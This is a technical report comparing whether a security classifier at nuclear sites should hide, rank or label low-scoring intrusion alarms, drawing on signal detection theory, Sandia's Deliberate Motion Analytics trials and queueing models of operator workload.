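# Hiding, ranking or grading security alarms: how a classifier's output should reach the alarm station operator

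## How an alarm reaches the operator and what a filter can do to it

A physical protection system is the combination of people, procedures and equipment that guards a nuclear site against sabotage and against theft of its material. Sensors and cameras help staff detect an intruder, fences and walls delay the intruder, and a response force intervenes. The site's security alarms go to an alarm station, where operators find out what caused them and call for help if they need it. The main alarm station at a site is called the central alarm station.

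Most alarms that reach the alarm station have harmless causes, such as wind shaking a fence, rain collecting under a microwave beam, or a fox crossing the cleared ground. A classifier, a program that rates how closely an event resembles an intrusion, can act as a filter by scoring each alarm on its way to the operator. The designer of the alarm station must then decide whether to hide low-scoring alarms, place them at the bottom of a list, or show them like the rest with a label that marks them as unlikely to be real. Any filter will eventually give a real intrusion a low score, and who can notice the error, if anyone, depends largely on which of these three designs the site uses.

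### From the fence to the response force

In its 2021 design handbook, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes a typical perimeter in which two fences enclose a cleared strip of ground. A microwave transmitter sends a beam along a stretch of the strip to a receiver, and cameras on towers cover the same ground under artificial light. Suppose a person climbs the outer fence at night and steps into the strip. The person's body disturbs the beam, the received signal changes, and the sensor raises an alarm. A cable carries the alarm to the console, which alerts the operator and shows the picture from the camera covering that stretch. The operator sees the person and calls the response force to report the location and nature of the intrusion.

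*Introduction to Alarm Assessment* (Furgal, 2008), a training module from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists nearly the same steps and puts the end of detection at the moment the operator sees the intruder. Security engineers call the operator's judgement of what caused an alarm "assessment". Until it is complete, nobody at the site knows whether there is anything to respond to.

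Video lets the operator assess an alarm quickly, and a recording of the seconds before the alarm helps when the cause has already left the picture. If a camera is out of order or fog covers the zone, the operator sends a patrol instead, and a correct assessment becomes less likely the longer the patrol takes to arrive. The IAEA suggests a video resolution of about 25 pixels per metre for noticing an object, and about 125 for telling a person from an animal or blowing debris.

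Assessment differs from surveillance, in which somebody watches a screen with no alarm to direct attention. People judge well when an alarm directs them where to look, but they do badly at surveillance, where Furgal puts their probability of detection at 0.1 to 0.2. If a filter hides a zone's alarms, the operator can catch an intruder there only by surveillance, or later, when a sensor further in responds.

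The operator's work is less orderly than the chain suggests. Speed (2019), in *Portable Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements*, interviewed two people who had done the job and identified the decisions it involves. The operator chooses which alarm to assess first, judges whether it is planned (a sensor test, for instance), harmless or a threat, and then decides whether to send officers, which ones, and to how many places. Speed, Woo and colleagues (2018), in *Human Factors in Security*, described a console whose operating procedure required the operator to acknowledge every alarm as it came in. When several arrived in quick succession, the menus and tick boxes soon overwhelmed the operator, who had developed the interface. A filter can help most at such moments, but it cannot simply remove the duty to assess alarms. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's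 guidance page *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*, the site's licensee must assess whether an alarm is genuine.

### Nuisance alarms, false alarms and false alerts

Security engineers divide alarms not caused by an intruder into nuisance alarms and false alarms. A nuisance alarm has a known, harmless cause, and the NRC glossary uses the words "reason known" to distinguish it. A false alarm has no identifiable outside cause, but faulty electronics inside the sensor may be responsible. Usage varies, and the IAEA counts false alarms as a kind of nuisance alarm that the equipment itself generates.

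Aragon, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual*, note that false alarms are also called unknown alarms, because an intruder trying to get past the sensor could have caused them. Anyone who trains a filter on a site's past alarms has to decide how to handle these cases, since labelling them all harmless could teach the filter to give a similar intrusion a low score.

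The same manual gives typical upper limits for an outdoor sensor of three nuisance alarms and one false alarm a day, averaged over 30 days. The limits for indoor sensors are a hundred times lower. A site with 50 outdoor sensors, each at these limits, would receive 200 alarms a day, or about one every seven minutes. This average doesn't show how much faster alarms arrive during a storm, when many sensors respond to the same wind at once.

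Psychologists who study alarms use "false alarm" more widely, for any alarm with no critical event behind it. They would call an alarm set off by a deer at the fence a false alarm, while security engineers would call it a nuisance alarm. Security engineers count false alarms per day, while psychologists divide them by the number of harmless events, so a "false alarm rate" of 0.1 means that one harmless event in ten sets off the system. In the rest of this report, "false alert" has the psychologists' meaning and "false alarm" has the security engineers' meaning.

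### Where a filter enters the probability of detection

Because detection needs both a working sensor and a correct judgement, engineers multiply the two probabilities:

probability of detection = probability of sensing × probability of correct assessment

Bishop (2008) teaches the formula in this form in *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors*, and the IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) gives the same one. If the sensor responds to 95 percent of intruders and the operator correctly assesses 90 percent of the resulting alarms, the probability of detection is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. An alarm that the operator ignores adds nothing to this probability, however good the sensor is. Aragon and colleagues add a third factor, the probability that the alarm reaches the console.

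Engineers measure sensing far more often than assessment. To credit a sensor with a 90 percent probability of sensing at 95 percent confidence, testers must record 30 detections in 30 attempts. Aragon and colleagues set the other factors to 1 for convenience in such component tests. Speed and colleagues complain that evaluations of whole security systems also often stop at the console and leave out the person who reads it.

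A filter that hides alarms multiplies the probability of detection by another factor, the probability that a real intrusion scores high enough to appear. If that factor is 0.95 in the example, detection falls from 0.86 to 0.81, unless the shorter list helps the operator. Correct assessment would have to rise from 90 percent to nearly 95 percent to make up the loss. Sensor designers accept the same trade-off when they use an AND gate, which sends an alarm only if two different sensors both respond. The IAEA recommends this as one way to cut nuisance alarms and notes that the pair is less likely to sense an intrusion than either sensor alone. A filter that only reorders or labels alarms doesn't add this factor, but it affects assessment by changing when and how carefully the operator looks.

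### Scores, thresholds and trust

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of decisions of this kind. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) sets out the usual version, in which every case has a value on a single scale, such as a filter's score. The values of real events form one bell curve and those of harmless events form another of the same width, with real events higher on average. The curves overlap, so a value in the middle could belong to either. The distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d'. A detector with a d' of zero cannot distinguish real events from harmless ones.

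The threshold is chosen separately from the detector's sensitivity, d'. A binary alarm system has one threshold and two outputs: it alarms on every value above the threshold and stays silent below it. A conservative threshold is high and misses more real events, while a liberal threshold is low and alarms more often. Suppose a real event is present in 10 of 100 cases, a base rate of 10 percent, and the detector has a d' of about 2.1. If a conservative threshold catches 80 percent of real events and alarms on 10 percent of harmless ones, a liberal threshold that catches 90 percent at the same d' alarms on 20 percent of harmless ones.

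| Of 100 cases, 10 of them real | Conservative threshold | Liberal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real events that raise an alert | 8 | 9 |
| Real events that pass in silence | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless events that raise an alert | 9 | 18 |
| Harmless events that pass in silence | 81 | 72 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8 of 17 (47%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Share of silences that are harmless | 81 of 83 (98%) | 72 of 73 (99%) |

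Lowering the threshold finds one more real event and adds nine false alerts. Only a better detector, one with a higher d', could reduce missed events and false alerts at the same time.

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real, and it depends on the base rate as much as on the detector. If one case in 100 were real instead of ten, the conservative threshold would give a positive predictive value of about 7 percent with the same equipment. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied the base rate across a series of experiments so that the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10 to 90 percent. They argue that operators learn their system's predictive values through experience, but not its hit rate or its rate of false alerts.

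That experience shapes two habits. Compliance is acting on an alert when it comes. Reliance is assuming that nothing is wrong, and so doing nothing, until an alert comes. False alerts mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, although some experiments have found that false alerts reduce both. The cry-wolf effect is the drop in compliance after many false alerts, when people respond more slowly or less often. Manzey and colleagues describe two experiments from 1995 that measured it. In one, by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39 percent of alarms were real and slowly when only 25 percent were. In the other, by Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be real. If an alarm station operator did this when a quarter of alarms were real, without knowing which, about three quarters of the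 real ones would go unanswered.

Moving the threshold tends to increase either compliance with alerts or reliance on the system to keep watch, at the expense of the other. In 2007 Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, asked student pilots to hold a cursor on target while an imperfect alert warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. Over 80 aircraft, the alert produced 10 misses and 10 false alerts at a neutral setting, and 4 misses and 16 false alerts at a more liberal one. With the liberal setting the pilots complied less and did better at the cursor task, as one would expect if they could leave the watching to the alert.

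An operator who leans on the system in this way may be acting quite rationally. Douer and Meyer give the rule for an operator who also has evidence of their own, such as a video picture. The operator should declare an intrusion when that picture is at least β times as probable under an intrusion as under a harmless cause, where

β = (1 − P) / P × (benefit of dismissing a harmless event correctly) / (benefit of answering a real event correctly)

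P is the probability of an intrusion before the operator looks, and each benefit is the gain from deciding correctly rather than wrongly. With equal benefits and a base rate of 10 percent, β is 9. After an alert at the conservative threshold, P rises to 8 in 17 and β falls to about 1.1. After silence, P falls to 2 in 83 and β rises to about 40. These figures assume that the operator knows the probabilities and that the picture does not mislead in the same cases as the system. A sensible operator therefore requires much stronger evidence of an intrusion when the system has rated a case harmless. This is usually right, but it makes the operator more likely to dismiss a real intrusion that the system has rated harmless.

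### One list of alarms, shown in three ways

The three designs are easiest to compare on the same list of alarms. In this example, six alarms came in during a gust of wind and are waiting when the operator turns to the screen. The filter has scored each from 0 to 100, with higher scores for events that look more like an intrusion. The operator cannot see the column of causes.

| Order of arrival | Actual cause | Score | Suppression | Ranking | Graded display |
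|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wind on the fence | 12 | Hidden | 5th | "Unlikely" |
| 2 | Person | 15 | Hidden | 4th | "Unlikely" |
| 3 | Deer | 64 | Shown | 2nd | "Likely" |
| 4 | Wind on the fence | 8 | Hidden | 6th | "Unlikely" |
| 5 | Maintenance worker | 81 | Shown | 1st | "Likely" |
| 6 | Rain | 31 | Shown | 3rd | "Possible" |

Suppression hides every alarm that scores below a threshold, here 20, and leaves the operator with three of the six. Ranking shows all six in order of score, with the maintenance worker at the top and a gust of wind at the bottom. A graded display keeps the alarms in order of arrival and labels each with a word or colour to show how likely it is to be real. Researchers call this last design a likelihood alarm system, and it goes back to the 1980s. Consoles can mix the designs, for example by ranking alarms and hiding the lowest-scoring ones.

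The second alarm is a filter miss, a real intrusion that the filter scores low. It can meet one of four fates.

A filter can suppress an alarm so that the operator never sees it. The sensor has worked and the camera may have recorded everything, but the operator has no reason to look.

Ranking may bring a real alarm to the operator too late. If each assessment takes 30 seconds and an intruder sets off the second alarm to arrive, an operator working in order of arrival reaches it after 30 seconds. An operator working down the ranking reaches it after 90 seconds if three other alarms score higher. The intruder moves on during the extra minute. Ranking causes no delay when only one alarm is waiting. The delay grows with the length of the queue, and higher-scoring alarms that keep arriving can prolong it.

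The operator may see the alarm and ignore it because it is labelled "unlikely" or, less directly, because it is ranked near the bottom.

Or the operator may open the video and assess the alarm, and the site can then still detect the intrusion despite the filter. But the operator can also misjudge the alarm. Speed and colleagues gave student interns 1,000 pictures to search for a perfect letter T among Ls and misshapen Ts. In one condition the only T came in the last picture, and one of 13 participants found it, although all 13 had it in front of them. The task was artificial, the group was small and the results were preliminary.

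A joint miss is a real event that the system and the operator together leave unanswered. It can happen because the system never shows the intrusion to the operator or shows it too late, because the operator ignores it, or because the operator dismisses it even though the filter scored it high. Deciding which design is safest therefore requires counting joint misses, not only the filter's errors.

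### Likelihood and urgency

A filter's score estimates only how likely an alarm is to be real. An operator with several alarms waiting also has to judge how soon each one needs action, which depends on other facts. The former operators whom Speed interviewed would choose the first alarm to assess partly by its location, the priority the system gives it and the site's written orders on what matters most. An alarm at a vault door leaves less time to act than one at the outer fence, even if the fence alarm is much more likely to be real.

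Designers of graded warnings often don't separate how likely a threat is from how severe it is. The IAEA mentions systems that sort simultaneous alarms "in the order of importance", which could mean either. One version of the cockpit alert that Wickens and Colcombe tested had two grades of warning, red for aircraft predicted to pass within three miles and amber for those at three or four miles, where a conflict was hard to predict. They called it a likelihood alert but expected it to inform pilots about the severity of a threat. Miss distance indicates both, because a closer pass is more likely to be a conflict and is also more severe.

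At a nuclear site, an alarm that looks little like an intrusion can still be the one the operator should open first. If the second alarm on the list of six had come from the vault door, a filter that scored alarms only on their likeness to an intrusion could still have given it 15, but the operator would have had good reason to open it before the others.

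## The case for hiding low-scoring alarms

Engineers who build filters for nuclear perimeters hide low-scoring alarms mainly because there are too many to show. Radar can cover a wide area of open ground, but it also responds to swaying branches and falling rain. Evans, Russell and Cipiti (2022), in *New Security Concepts for Advanced Reactors*, report that most radar sensors can produce 100 to 1,000 nuisance alarms in under an hour of light rain and wind.

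Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, shows a radar screen from a brief rain shower, with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one. At 30 seconds per alarm, an operator would need about 50 minutes to assess them all, and Russell thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to pick out the intruder. A second picture shows the same kind of screen without the nuisance alarms, but it illustrates the aim rather than a measured result.

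Sandia and a small company, Management Sciences Inc., developed Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) to hide the many nuisance alarms and show operators the rare real one. DMA relies mainly on how an object moves. Sandia researchers had also tried to filter alarms by what an object looks like. In *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* (2018), Sahakian, Verzi and colleagues combined a neural network that classified single video frames with algorithms that judged a whole sequence of frames. They wanted to cut nuisance and false alarms so that operators could concentrate on the most relevant threats.

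### How DMA turns sensor hits into an alarm

DMA starts from hits, which are sensor reports that something was at a certain place and time. Hits can come from radar, from video software that detects moving objects, or in principle from lidar, which measures distance with reflected light. Each sensor makes mistakes that another can correct. For example, a drop of water running down a camera lens can look like a large object far away because the camera doesn't measure distance. Radar does, so it detects nothing there.

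DMA matches hits from different sensors by place and time and joins those that could belong to one object into a track. Because it is often unclear which hits belong together, DMA keeps several possible groupings and updates their probabilities as new hits arrive, a method called multi-hypothesis tracking. It then checks each track's position, direction and speed, and raises an alarm only if the track shows deliberate motion toward the site. Raindrops and branches produce many hits, but these seldom form a consistent path.

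An ordinary AND gate always requires two sensors to respond. DMA requires agreement for some tracks and accepts a single sensor for others, so a weakness in one sensor need not cause it to miss an intruder. *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) describes how DMA can also postpone a decision when more information is likely to come, while giving priority to threats that look imminent. Waiting should make the decision more accurate, but it leaves the response force less time to act. In one of the paper's examples, radar alarms filled a 15-hour record and DMA declared two alarms, both for people crossing the detection zone.

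By September 2025, Sandia had combined radar with video, radar with thermal radar, and video with a buried line sensor. A testbed planned for 2026 was to add lidar.

### What the tests found

American guidance gives two benchmarks. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the first, a 90 percent probability of detection at 95 percent confidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses "detection" to mean what other engineers call sensing, which doesn't include the operator's assessment. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), also known as Regulatory Guide 5.44, sets the second, a goal of at most one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day. A zone is a stretch of perimeter, usually no longer than 100 metres.

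At a programme review in April 2026, Sandia presented results from rough ground beyond a perimeter fence. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) lists 140 attempts, 35 each at a slow walk, a run, a crawl on hands and knees, and a belly crawl. DMA detected all of them. *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (Russell, 2021) had already shown the same table.

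Russell concludes from each set of 35 that the probability of sensing is at least 92 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The figure is easy to derive. If the true probability is p, the chance of 35 detections in a row is p multiplied by itself 35 times. The lower bound is the value of p at which so good a run would happen only one time in 20:

p³⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.918

The same calculation gives a lower bound of 90.5 percent for 30 successes in 30 attempts, which is why that result meets the regulator's 90 percent requirement. A single miss among the 35 would have lowered the bound to about 87 percent. Testers would need 299 successes without a miss to show a probability of at least 99 percent.

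The bound allows for a miss rate anywhere from zero to eight intruders in 100. It is also an average over the test ground. The testers crossed a 100-metre line at 35 points about three metres apart, making each movement once at each point, so they learned little about any single point. The bound applies only to intruders who resemble the testers, in similar weather and with the same sensors. The NRC's guide presumes that adversaries are determined and knowledgeable, and such people would not choose their route the way the testers did.

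On the other hand, the testers counted alarms that DMA declared, so the 92 percent covers the sensors and filter together and already reflects any losses from the filter in those trials.

The evidence on nuisance alarms is weaker for this site than for others. Over 28 hours, the radar produced 15,388 nuisance alarms, the video software produced 143,211, and DMA produced none. Russell warned in 2021 that this period was too short to specify performance, and a simple calculation supports this. If nuisance alarms arrived at random at a steady average of 2.6 a day, about 5 percent of 28-hour periods would have none. The count therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, a rate more than twice the regulator's goal.

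Sandia has run longer trials. *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) describes a conventional two-fence perimeter where radar and video produced over 150,000 nuisance alarms in six months of 2015 and DMA produced one. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2023) describes a simulated small reactor where the radar produced about ten million nuisance alarms in some 60 days. Russell gives no DMA count for the whole period but estimates that DMA produced no nuisance alarms in two sets of radar data, one of about 1.2 million alarm points and the other of about 0.39 million.

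Animals are harder to filter out than weather. In an earlier trial of a single zone, DMA let through 20 nuisance alarms in 24 days, all of them from wildlife. At one nuclear plant where Sandia tried DMA, wildlife kept it from meeting the US Department of Energy's limit on nuisance alarms. Signal detection theory would predict this difficulty. A deer walks along a path as a person does, so animals' scores overlap more with people's scores than rain's do. A designer can hide alarms from rain and miss few intruders, but hiding most alarms from deer as well requires a threshold high enough to hide some people.

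Sandia also ran a larger set of detection trials at the simulated reactor, with sensors covering the whole perimeter. The April 2026 presentation lists 576 trials: 408 straight across the detection zone, 120 at the corners and 48 on diagonal paths. To simulate the belly crawl, the team dragged a 12-inch aluminium ball, which reflects radar about as weakly as a person crawling. Russell concludes that the results exceed the Department of Energy's requirements for a perimeter. His October 2023 slides listed 732 trials for this testbed, and most of the difference is in the diagonal paths.

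### What the saving pays for

Sandia estimates that a perimeter designed around DMA would cost 40 percent less than a traditional one. Evans and colleagues estimated costs of about $4.5 million for the traditional design and $2.65 million for the new one at a square site with a 1,600-metre perimeter. The new design saves on construction because a central radar and a steerable thermal camera replace the microwave sensors and fixed cameras along the fence, and the site no longer needs an inner fence, perimeter lighting or cable trenches. The estimates are based on published building costs rather than the costs of a finished site. Horowitz expects that a plant replacing the traditional perimeter would need several exemptions from current rules.

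Hiding alarms saves money here only indirectly, by making the central radar usable. Ten million nuisance alarms in 60 days is about 167,000 a day, or about two a second. At 30 seconds each, they would keep 58 operators busy around the clock. Ranking or labelling that many alarms would still leave too many for a person to read, so any design with a sensitive radar has to remove most of them before they reach an operator.

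But these counts are of individual radar hits, and one swaying bush can cause a great many. Once DMA has joined the hits into tracks, there may be few enough rejected tracks to show the operator. The counts therefore strongly support hiding individual hits, but give much weaker support for hiding every track the filter rejects.

### When a filter raises the probability of detection

With the filter's factor written in, the product for a site that hides alarms is:

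probability of detection = probability of sensing × probability of passing the filter × probability of correct assessment

The middle term can never exceed 1, so hiding alarms lowers the result unless it allows one of the other terms to rise. Suppression pays when

(new sensing ÷ old sensing) × (new assessment ÷ old assessment) > 1 ÷ probability of passing the filter

If 95 percent of sensed intrusions pass, sensing and assessment must together improve by a factor of more than 1.053. The following invented figures show how much the result depends on the starting point.

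| Situation | Sensing | Passing the filter | Assessment | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, no filter | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Quiet day, filter added, nothing else changed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Quiet day, filter and more sensitive sensors | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Quiet day, filter, more sensitive sensors and better assessment | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Storm, no filter, operator overwhelmed | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
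| Storm, filter added | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Hiding low-scoring alarms greatly helps a site whose operator is overwhelmed, even if the filter hides one real intrusion in 20, but does little for a site with good sensors and an unhurried operator. The builders of DMA have overwhelmed operators in mind. Blemel (2024), in *Advanced Sensor Fusion Using Low-Cost Sensors for Dramatic Physical Security Cost Reduction*, argues that constant nuisance alarms reduce confidence in the system and make monitoring staff complacent. Laboratory evidence on the cry-wolf effect is consistent with this argument, and in some experiments people working with a conservative threshold did best.

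However, the sensing rate and the filter's pass rate are not independent. When engineers make a sensor more sensitive, the additional intruders it detects are the ones that barely disturbed it before. Their faint signals give the filter less information, so these intruders may well be the most likely to score low. Suppose a more sensitive setting raises sensing from 80 to 95 percent of intruders, and the filter passes 95 percent of the original group but only 60 percent of the additional intruders. The share of all intruders who reach the operator's screen is then 0.76 + 0.09, or 85 percent. That is better than 80 percent, but well short of the 90 percent expected if the original pass rate applied to everyone.

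Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes a similar trade-off in air cargo screening. In her invented example, 100 of 10,100 items contain a threat. A first scanner alarms on 590 items, 90 of them real threats, so only 15 percent of its alarms are real. A second, better scanner then examines those 590 items and alarms on 108, 88 of them real threats, which raises the share to 81 percent. In this tiered system, as Cazares calls it, the second scanner removes 480 of the 500 false alarms but misses two of the 90 threats.

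Losing two threats seems minor if the alternative is an operator who ignores alarms. Most participants in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. Operators who did the same would answer about 14 of the 90 real threats that the first scanner found. With the second scanner in place, they would answer about 72 of 88.

In one respect, the example makes suppression look more effective than it would be at a nuclear site. One item in 100 is a threat in the example, but intrusions are far rarer there, so a much smaller share of the alarms passed on by a filter of the same quality would be real. Cazares also notes that the ten threats missed by the first scanner never reach the second. Likewise, nobody sees the two that the second scanner misses unless someone checks the items it has cleared.

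### A switch with two positions

When DMA declares an alarm, it closes a dry contact switch, a pair of electrical contacts that are either open or closed. Alarm consoles already read such switches from ordinary sensors, so a site can connect DMA without replacing its console. Evans and colleagues explain that DMA's output looks like that of a microwave sensor. DMA's controller also points a camera at the spot and follows the intruder, which gives the operator a good picture to assess.

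The switch can only be open or closed. It closes in the same way for a track that barely qualified as for one beyond all doubt, and it stays open for a rejected track, as it would for an empty field. Any score or probability the algorithm computed is lost before it reaches the operator's screen, so no console could use the signal to rank or grade alarms. For the operator, DMA is therefore a binary alarm system. This limit comes from the choice of interface, not from the algorithm. Blemel's list of outputs also includes links to alarm-station software, web pages and mobile devices, any of which could carry a score.

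A defender of suppression can answer that sensors have always worked this way. The NRC's guide describes electric-field sensors with extra signal processing to separate people from nuisance sources, and fibre-optic sensors whose users set how strong and how long a disturbance must be to count as an alarm. Operators never see disturbances that fall below those settings, and this isn't regarded as hiding alarms. On this view, DMA is a better sensor, and the right test is whether the system as a whole detects intruders.

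The argument is sound for a new perimeter, where the radar and the filter arrive together and testers measure them together. It is less convincing where a site adds a filter to existing sensors, because the operator would stop seeing some of the alarms that now reach the station. The present American rules also do not treat DMA as just another sensor. Horowitz concludes that a plant relying on it for both detection and assessment would need exemptions or approved alternatives.

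The regulator's goal for nuisance alarms still favours hiding alarms. A perimeter with 17 zones, each at the limit of one nuisance and one false alarm a day, would send the operator 34 alarms a day, or one every 42 minutes. Hiding some of them brings a noisy site closer to the goal. Ranking or labelling them doesn't reduce their number, so it would help only if the regulator agreed not to count those marked as unlikely to be real.

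The guide is voluntary and dates from 1997. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* calls it technically out of date and says it does not account for new technologies. The NRC's draft revision, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), was still not final in April 2026. According to Horowitz, the draft would let the NRC consider systems like DMA after tests by the plant and by a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory. Sandia is a national laboratory, but it helped develop DMA and ran the tests described above, so a different body would have to do the independent testing.

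### An intrusion that nobody sees

The obvious objection to hiding low-scoring alarms is that if the classifier wrongly gives a real intruder a low score, the operator never sees the alarm, whereas ranking or labelling it low would keep it on the screen.

One reply, drawing on Evans and colleagues, is that without a filter, engineers have to make the sensors less sensitive to keep nuisance alarms tolerable, and a stealthy intruder may then raise no alarm at all. Operators cannot notice an alarm that the sensor never raised or one that a filter has hidden, so the two arrangements should be compared by how many intruders each lets pass without showing the operator an alarm.

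Suppose that a sensor at a tolerable setting responds to 88 of 100 intruders, so the operator misses 12. At a more sensitive setting, the sensor responds to 98, but a filter hides four of them, so the operator misses six. If two of the four hidden intruders would also have set off the less sensitive sensor, the change has lost two intruders the operator would have seen and gained eight the operator would have missed. The four hidden alarms also leave a record that somebody could audit later, while an intruder who never sets off the sensor leaves none.

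This reply works only if the site makes its sensors more sensitive. If it adds a filter without changing their settings, no new intruder becomes detectable, and nothing offsets the intruders the filter wrongly rejects unless the operator assesses the remaining alarms better. The reply is also an argument against having no filter. Ranking and graded displays could use the same sensitive sensors and the same scores, provided the filter first reduced the hits to a manageable number of tracks. The case for hiding a rejected track instead of ranking or grading it depends on how much of the operator's attention the track would take, which Sandia's counts of radar and video alarms do not measure.

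After discussing the test results with Sandia in July 2024, the NRC asked for a vulnerability assessment, in which specialists try to pass through the detection zone without causing an alarm, to learn whether DMA had weaknesses that ordinary trials would not reveal. Russell's plan of September 2025 scheduled trials with several agencies for March or April 2026 and required NRC specialists to take part. For every failure, the team was to determine whether the sensors or the algorithm had caused it, and so whether to count the loss in the sensing term or the filter term. The plan covered only physical intrusion because the software was still development code and not ready for a cybersecurity review.

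In April 2026, Russell gave June as the completion date. Sandia had expected to restrict the report and perhaps classify an appendix, and no outcome appears to have been made public by December 2026.

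## The case for ranking alarms by score

Ranking alarms by score keeps every alarm on the operator's list and changes only the order. Because the operator's attention is limited, the alarms that look most like an intrusion come first. The filter will sometimes give a real intruder a low score, but an operator who works far enough down the list will still open that alarm.

In *Effectiveness assessment of improvement measures in physical protection system monitoring center*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2021) judged that prioritising alarms would help operators at a nuclear power plant work more efficiently with their equipment. They based this on the fuzzy analytic hierarchy process, which turns comparative judgements into numerical weights, rather than on a trial with operators. Queueing theory gives a firmer estimate of how much ranking helps and how much harm it does when the filter is wrong.

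### An operator as a queue

Most analyses of physical protection assume that the operator is free when an intruder's alarm arrives. *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues at Sandia, 2016) instead models the alarm station as a queue. Alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate, and operators assess them in order of arrival. Each assessment takes about 45 seconds, so one operator working nonstop could assess at most 80 alarms an hour, or 1,920 a day. Waits become long well below that rate because random arrivals bunch together.

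The model adds one second to each alarm for switching from another task. To represent the cry-wolf effect, it also adds a delay for lost trust, which is zero up to 40 alarms an hour per operator, 10 seconds between 40 and 80, and 20 seconds above that. With a 10-second trust delay, each alarm takes 56 seconds, and the most an operator can handle falls to about 64 an hour. An operator who seemed to have time to spare at 70 alarms an hour would then be overwhelmed.

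Bandlow and colleagues used these times to estimate the probability of interruption, meaning the chance that guards would reach an intruder before the intruder reached a target in the middle of a site 400 metres square. Guards took about 70 seconds to arrive once called. In a design with 272 sensors, the highest probability with three operators was above 0.999. With the sensors at their most sensitive setting, a single operator could never clear the queue, and the probability fell to zero.

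The model's inputs are notional because Bandlow and colleagues had no data on working operators, and the published experiments they found used tasks too unlike alarm assessment. The model therefore shows how waits grow with the alarm rate but doesn't predict the wait at any real site. It also ignores priorities among alarms, which Bandlow and colleagues call a weakness and leave to future work.

### Opening the high scores first

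The order of service is easy to change. Suppose that one operator takes 45 seconds per alarm, with no extra delays, and that the filter puts 10 alarms an hour in a high class and the rest in a low class. The operator finishes the alarm in hand, then opens any high-scoring alarm that is waiting, and turns to the low class only when the high class is empty. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give the general formula for such a queue, which they apply to radiologists reading scans. With two classes it becomes:

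average wait, high class = R / (1 − ρ_H)

average wait, low class = R / [(1 − ρ_H) × (1 − ρ)]

average wait without ranking = R / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the operator's time spent on all alarms, and ρ_H is the share spent on high-scoring alarms. R is the average time a new alarm waits for the operator to finish the one in hand. It equals half the arrival rate times the average squared assessment time, which is about 2,045 square seconds with the model's 10 percent spread. At 60 alarms an hour, R is about 17 seconds, ρ is 0.75 and ρ_H is 0.125.

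| Alarms an hour | Wait without ranking | Wait, high-scoring | Wait, low-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23 seconds | 13 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 60 | 68 seconds | 20 seconds | 78 seconds |
| 76 | 7.2 minutes | 25 seconds | 8.2 minutes |
| 100 | Grows without limit | 26 seconds | Grows without limit |

Ranking doesn't help the operator assess alarms any faster, so the average wait over all alarms stays the same. At 60 alarms an hour, 50 low-scoring alarms each wait about 10 seconds longer so that 10 high-scoring ones can each wait about 49 seconds less. This exchange shortens the average wait for a real intrusion as long as the filter puts more than one intrusion in six in the high class, which is the share that random sorting would put there.

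At 60 alarms an hour, guards reach an intruder whose alarm scores high about 135 seconds after the sensor goes off, which includes 20 seconds of waiting, 45 of assessment and 70 of travel. They reach an intruder whose alarm scores low after about 193 seconds. Without ranking, they would reach every intruder after about 183 seconds, so when the filter misses an intruder, ranking delays the guards by only about 10 seconds.

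At 76 alarms an hour, a low-scoring alarm caused by an intruder waits more than eight minutes for the operator to look at it, about seven times as long as the guards need to arrive. But if the operator handled alarms in the order they came in, every intruder alarm would wait more than seven minutes, almost as long as the low-scoring ones wait under ranking.

However, the result for low-scoring alarms depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If the task-switching and trust delays raise the time per alarm to 56 seconds, then at 60 alarms an hour high-scoring alarms wait 31 seconds and low-scoring alarms wait nearly eight minutes. Real alarms also bunch more than the formula allows for, especially in a storm.

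### Suppression by backlog

Above 80 alarms an hour, the operator in this example cannot keep up. At 100 an hour, the operator assesses all 10 high-scoring alarms but only 70 of the 90 low-scoring ones, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches about 60 after a three-hour storm. If an intruder then sets off a sensor, an operator working in order of arrival would take 45 minutes to reach that alarm. With the ranked list, the operator would reach it in 26 seconds if it scores high.

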